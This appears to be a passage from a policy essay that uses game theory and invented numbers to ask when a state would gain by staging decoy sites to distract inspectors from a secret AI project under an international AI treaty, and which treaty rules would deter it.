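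The accusers can change their behaviour as well, and baiting is meant to change it in Norland's favour. Avenhaus analyses a game in which inspections sometimes raise false alarms that hurt both sides. An inspector who was sure that the state was complying would stop inspecting, to avoid the false alarms, and the state could then cheat safely. In the game's equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, the state cheats with probability q:

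1/q = 1 + (K × t)/(F × α)

K is how much worse an undetected violation is for the inspector than a detected one, and t is the chance of detecting a violation. F is how much a false alarm hurts the inspector, and α is how often false alarms happen. With K = 10, t = 0.5, F = 1 and α = 0.1, the state cheats about 2 percent of the time. If public ridicule raises F to 5, the state cheats about 9 percent of the time. False alarms are accidents in Avenhaus's game, so it doesn't describe Norland exactly, but it shows why a state would want false alarms to hurt the inspector.

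Avenhaus proposes that the inspector credibly announce a policy of always inspecting, with a stated tolerance for false alarms. The state then does best by complying. Estmark would struggle to keep such a promise after a humiliating visit, which is a reason for inspections that no government has to request. An accuser that knows about staging can also keep some analysts watching the rest of Norland whenever a new site appears, which pushes p₁ back towards p₀.

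Finally, leaders may put the wrong numbers into the formula. If Norland's officials think a is 0.2 but it is really 0.5, the factory costs 12 instead of 6 and backfires. They should also expect it to cost 12 and backfire if they think a is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, since the average is 0.5. Officials afraid to give their ruler bad news will tend to report the lower figure.

A state's estimate of the likely response to a violation can also go out of date. The political scientist William Spaniel, replying to Debs and Monteiro on the causes of the Iraq war, argues that Saddam Hussein had little reason to expect an invasion until 100,000 American troops arrived in Kuwait, because the United States had answered years of violations with only occasional air strikes. Iraq then cooperated much more, but the United States still invaded the next month. Debs and Monteiro answer that the chief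 inspector's reports remained ambiguous until the war began. On either account, a late confession might not help a state that had staged suspicious activity.

### A great power, a client and an isolated state

The same factory could benefit one state and backfire on another. The table compares three states using invented numbers. In each case, c is 2, e is 0.5, d is 0.2, L is 100, and an attack would cost 400.

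| | Great power with a seat on the deciding body | Client with a patron there | Isolated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery, without and with staging | 15% and 12% | 30% and 20% | 30% and 20% |
| Gain from staging | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that the parties act (a) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Penalty (S) | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of attack | 0% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Total cost | 5 | 8 | 26 |
| Result | 2 worse off | 2 better off | 16 worse off |

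A great power has the least use for the tactic because it is already the best protected. Under the MIRI draft, it can veto an inspection of its real site, so a decoy adds little. Its main worry is that the other great power, which has its own intelligence services, might respond by resuming large training runs. For this reason, its penalty is the highest in the table.

If the treaty took away the veto, a great power's chance of discovery might match the client's, at 30 percent with plain hiding and 20 percent with staging. Staging would then lower its total expected loss from cheating by 5, to 25. That is still more than the 15 it would expect to lose by plain hiding under the veto, so removing the veto would make cheating less attractive even though it would make decoys more attractive.

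The client comes out ahead because its patron can block a response and discourage an attack, but the client does not control the patron. With these numbers, staging backfires once a rises above 0.3. A patron might protect an ally accused of using chlorine, which does not threaten the patron. It has much less reason to protect a secret project that it thinks could kill its own population or overtake its own AI industry. If Norland told the patron about the factory, more people could leak the secret, but if Norland hid it, the patron might defend Norland in public, learn the truth later and feel betrayed.

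For the isolated state, the tactic backfires even without any risk of attack, because the other costs total 18. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could detect and deter secret projects even in countries that never joined the treaty. Such a coalition would have little need for an isolated state's consent. But North Korea was isolated in 1999 and received food after the visit to its empty tunnel, so we can't safely assume that a is high.

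An isolated state might do better by agreeing to restraint in exchange for concessions. Spaniel argues that inspections make a secret weapons programme more expensive by closing off the cheapest places to run it. The state then has less to gain from cheating, so its rivals can offer a smaller concession to prevent cheating. If Norland could get relief from sanctions in return for giving up its AI project, staging suspicious activity might spoil the deal.

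### Which treaty rules would change the result

In the original example, where a is 0.2, drafters could make the factory break even by doubling a to 0.4, raising e from 0.5 to 1, or tripling S from 20 to 60. An e of 1 is unattainable, and a very harsh penalty may lower a, because governments hesitate to impose one on a trading partner over an empty building. A moderate penalty that they would impose is probably a better deterrent.

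To raise a, the treaty could make some penalties automatic unless the parties vote to stop them, and deny an accused state a vote on its own case. Scher and colleagues mention an option in which American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's large chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's without any vote. They suggest this to discourage withdrawal. It would be an extreme response to staging, and it would not disable chips that nobody had found.

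Several rules could raise e. Aumann and Lindell suggest that parties save their work to disk at every step, so that they cannot use a crashed computer as an excuse for abandoning a procedure. A treaty could similarly require the owners of buildings with large cooling systems to keep contracts and payment records, and treat a missing file as a breach. Inspectors could also question staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* predicts that having inspectors work alongside employees at AI companies and data centres would make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. Inspectors might also meet workers who had helped to set up the factory.

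The MIRI draft already makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation in itself. If Norland's security service jailed a guard for talking about the factory, Estmark could accuse Norland of a violation that was easier to prove than the staging. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that a government might see this as paying its citizens to betray it.

The parties could raise S by placing some of their AI data centres in third countries, which Scher and colleagues also suggest as a way to discourage withdrawal. The host country could seize Norland's data centres there quickly, without sending anyone into Norland. However, this would deter only a state with a large lawful AI industry.

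Drafters could also reduce the gain. If visits to sites that turned out to be staged did not count towards the yearly inspection limit, and the technical body kept enough staff to follow other leads at the same time, p₁ might rise from 20 to 24 percent. The gain would then be 6, equal to the cost at a = 0.2, and governments would not need to agree on a punishment.

All of these rules also burden honest states. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, cooperation is possible only if each country gains more from the agreement than it loses from the inspections needed to deter cheating. The United States and China would probably accept better records and larger inspection teams more readily than losing their veto, even though the veto does more to keep *a* low.
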